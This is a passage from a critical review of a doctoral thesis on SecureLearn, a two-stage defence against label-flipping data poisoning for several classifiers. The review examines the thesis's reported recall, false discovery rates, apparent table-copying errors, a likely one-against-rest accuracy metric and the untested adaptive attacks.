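For the forest, the tree and the network, recall in the cleaning table is within two points of precision with FORT in 51 of 54 tests, across all attacks and poisoning rates on the two digit sets. Naive Bayes is an exception, perhaps because it predicts some digits far too often, which makes average precision and average recall differ.

If the cleaning table shows cleaning alone, cleaning had already brought the network on USPS to 98.4% recall, which left FORT almost nothing to improve. If it shows all of SecureLearn, the thesis contains no results for cleaning alone, and FORT's contribution is unknown. FORT without cleaning may also have happened to do as well as cleaning without FORT, but that would be a strange coincidence across 51 tests.

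Separating the effects of the two stages would require an ablation, in which each classifier is trained on the same poisoned data with no defence, with cleaning alone, with FORT alone and with both. Without one, readers cannot attribute to FORT the fall from 0.18 to 0.01 for the neural network on USPS.

The three exceptions among the 54 tests all concern the forest on MNIST at 10% poison. The FORT table gives it a false discovery rate of 0.01, while the cleaning table gives a recall of about 91%. These figures cannot describe the same model, because a model that mislabels about 9% of the images would have an average false discovery rate of about 4% even if its mistakes were distributed as favourably as possible over ten classes of similar size. At 15% poison, the rate without FORT jumps from 0.02 to at least 0.16, which also suggests that the figures for 10% are wrong.

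### What did the cleaning stage find?

Paracha writes that SecureLearn detects at least half of the poisoned examples whatever the attack or data set. Most of the results are consistent with this, but the lowest detection rates for the decision tree were 46.4% on MNIST and 44.7% on USPS. The share of poisoned examples that SecureLearn restored to the right class varied even more, from 16% for the decision tree on USPS to 100% for naive Bayes on Iris.

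Oddly, SecureLearn's reported detection rates for random label flips in MNIST varied with the classifier. They were 52% to 66% for the forest, 46% to 64% for the tree and 96% to 98% for naive Bayes. The rates should be roughly the same for all three, because the cleaning stage compares each example with its neighbours before the final classifier trains, and random label poisoning does not depend on the classifier either.

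Copying mistakes may explain part of this. The MNIST figures for the forest and the neural network match in all but one column, where the network's lowest correction rate (59.33%) is higher than its highest (49.2%). The 59.33% also appears in the network's USPS results. The naive Bayes figures look the most plausible, since Paracha's own nearest-neighbour classifiers labelled about 97% of MNIST digits correctly.

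### Were the test labels correct?

A fair test needs correct labels in the test set. However, when defining the metrics, Paracha describes the test set as a split from the combined clean and poisoned data. If 20% of the test labels were wrong, for example, even a perfect classifier would have a measured false discovery rate of about 0.20.

Some of the results fit this suspicion. Without FORT, the forest's false discovery rates on USPS under the outlier-oriented attack were 0.09, 0.15 and 0.20 at poisoning rates of 10%, 15% and 20%. If SecureLearn cleaned the data before splitting it into training and test sets, it would also have corrected some test labels, and the false discovery rate would have fallen even if the classifier had not improved.

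However, the test labels may have been clean in some or all of the experiments, although the thesis leaves this uncertain. If a fifth of the test labels had been randomly flipped, the false discovery rate should have been at least about 0.20, because no classifier can predict random flips. The neural network on MNIST had a rate of 0.10 under random label poisoning at 20%. Paracha's descriptions of the attacks also refer to the training set.

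### How 57% recall can become 91% accuracy

Paracha claims in the summary that SecureLearn kept accuracy above 90% for all the models, but also acknowledges that naive Bayes had a recall of only about 57% on MNIST. MNIST's classes are nearly equal in size, which makes average recall nearly the same as ordinary accuracy, so the two figures cannot both be right if "accuracy" has its usual meaning.

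A possible explanation is that Paracha averaged ten one-against-rest accuracies. This measure treats the classifier as answering ten separate questions about each image: whether it is a 0, whether it is a 1, and so on. If the classifier calls a 3 an 8, it gets two of these answers wrong, those about 3 and 8, and the other eight right. With $C$ classes and an ordinary accuracy of $a$, the average one-against-rest accuracy is

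$$1-\frac{2(1-a)}{C}$$

For naive Bayes on MNIST, this gives $1-2(1-0.57)/10$, or about 91%. The classifier mislabels 430 of every 1,000 images, but only 860 of the corresponding 10,000 yes-or-no answers are wrong. A classifier that labelled every image a 3 would score 82%.

The averages in the thesis fit this explanation. Paracha reports an average accuracy of 94% for naive Bayes over the three data sets. Its recall averaged about 58% on MNIST, so its average ordinary accuracy could be at most about 86%, even with perfect scores on Iris and USPS. Applying the formula to the recall on each data set gives an average of about 95%. For the decision tree, the same calculation gives 96%, matching the average Paracha reports, while ordinary accuracy would be about 86%. Paracha does not confirm in the thesis that he calculated accuracy this way.

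If the reported figures are one-against-rest accuracy, the loss of accuracy from using SecureLearn needs the same correction. Paracha puts this loss at about 3%. Three points of one-against-rest accuracy are equivalent to fifteen points of ordinary accuracy with ten classes, and to four and a half points with the three species of Iris.

### Comparisons with other cleaning methods

Paracha compared SecureLearn with two earlier defences. One relabels examples by the votes of their nearest neighbours, and the other removes examples that make the model perform worse. The results for the forest on USPS support the claim that SecureLearn is better. Its recall was the highest in all nine tests, 1.6 to 9.2 points above the better of the other two defences. For the tree on USPS, its recall was also the highest in all nine tests, but by at most two points.

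The comparison on MNIST is unreliable. For every classifier, the filter's results on MNIST are the same as its results on Iris, apart from one or two figures for the tree. The relabelling method's recall for the neural network is also almost identical on the two data sets. Experiments on 150 flowers and 70,000 digits could hardly agree to two decimal places so often, so one set of figures has probably been copied over the other. If the MNIST figures are correct, the filter gives naive Bayes a recall of 84% to 95% on that data set, far above SecureLearn's 57% or 58%.

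Where the MNIST figures look like separate measurements, SecureLearn does not always outperform the other defences. For the decision tree at 10% poisoning, the relabelling method had a recall of about 87% under all three attacks, compared with 85.45% for SecureLearn. If SecureLearn's figures include FORT, all these comparisons are between a two-stage defence and defences that only clean the data.

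### What the thesis claims, and what nobody has tested

SecureLearn was tested only against attacks that use false labels, although Paracha calls it the first defence that works against all types of data poisoning and can be used with both traditional classifiers and neural networks. The tests included no backdoors, targeted attacks or clean-label poison, and the theoretical case for adversarial training is strongest against clean-label poison. They did cover an unusual range of classifiers, including trees and naive Bayes, on which few other multiclass defences have been tried.

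The summary's other claims are also broader than the results. It states that SecureLearn reduced the false discovery rate to 0.06 across all the models, but the rate was 0.06 or lower in only 52 of the 108 tests, and half of those were tests of the neural network. It also states that recall and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, were above 75%, although it then notes an exception for naive Bayes on MNIST.

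Paracha acknowledges other limits. The cleaning stage worked better on small data sets than on large ones. It may not be able to tell an exceptional but harmless record, such as an unusual packet of network traffic, from a poisoned one, and sensitive applications may need additional safeguards.

The attacker in these tests also did not know about SecureLearn. The 2017 paper *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* argues that this kind of evaluation cannot show that a defence will withstand a new attack, because it tests only known attacks and the space of possible attacks is almost limitless. The paper instead studies the whole range of attacks that could be made against a given defence.

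An attacker who knew about SecureLearn could concentrate false labels where they would win the neighbour votes. In *the robustness of popular multiclass machine learning models*, an anomaly filter found 63% of random label flips on average, but only 25% of flips chosen by clustering the data. That filter was not SecureLearn's, so the figures do not carry over directly. But such an attack would be a harder test than random flips, and FORT would copy any false labels that remained after cleaning.

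No independent test of FORT, with or without the cleaning stage, appears to have been published. Birmingham City University accepted the thesis in January 2026, and Paracha lists a paper on SecureLearn as submitted to a journal. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which appeared in September, compares two attacks on random forests and two linear classifiers but leaves defences to future work.
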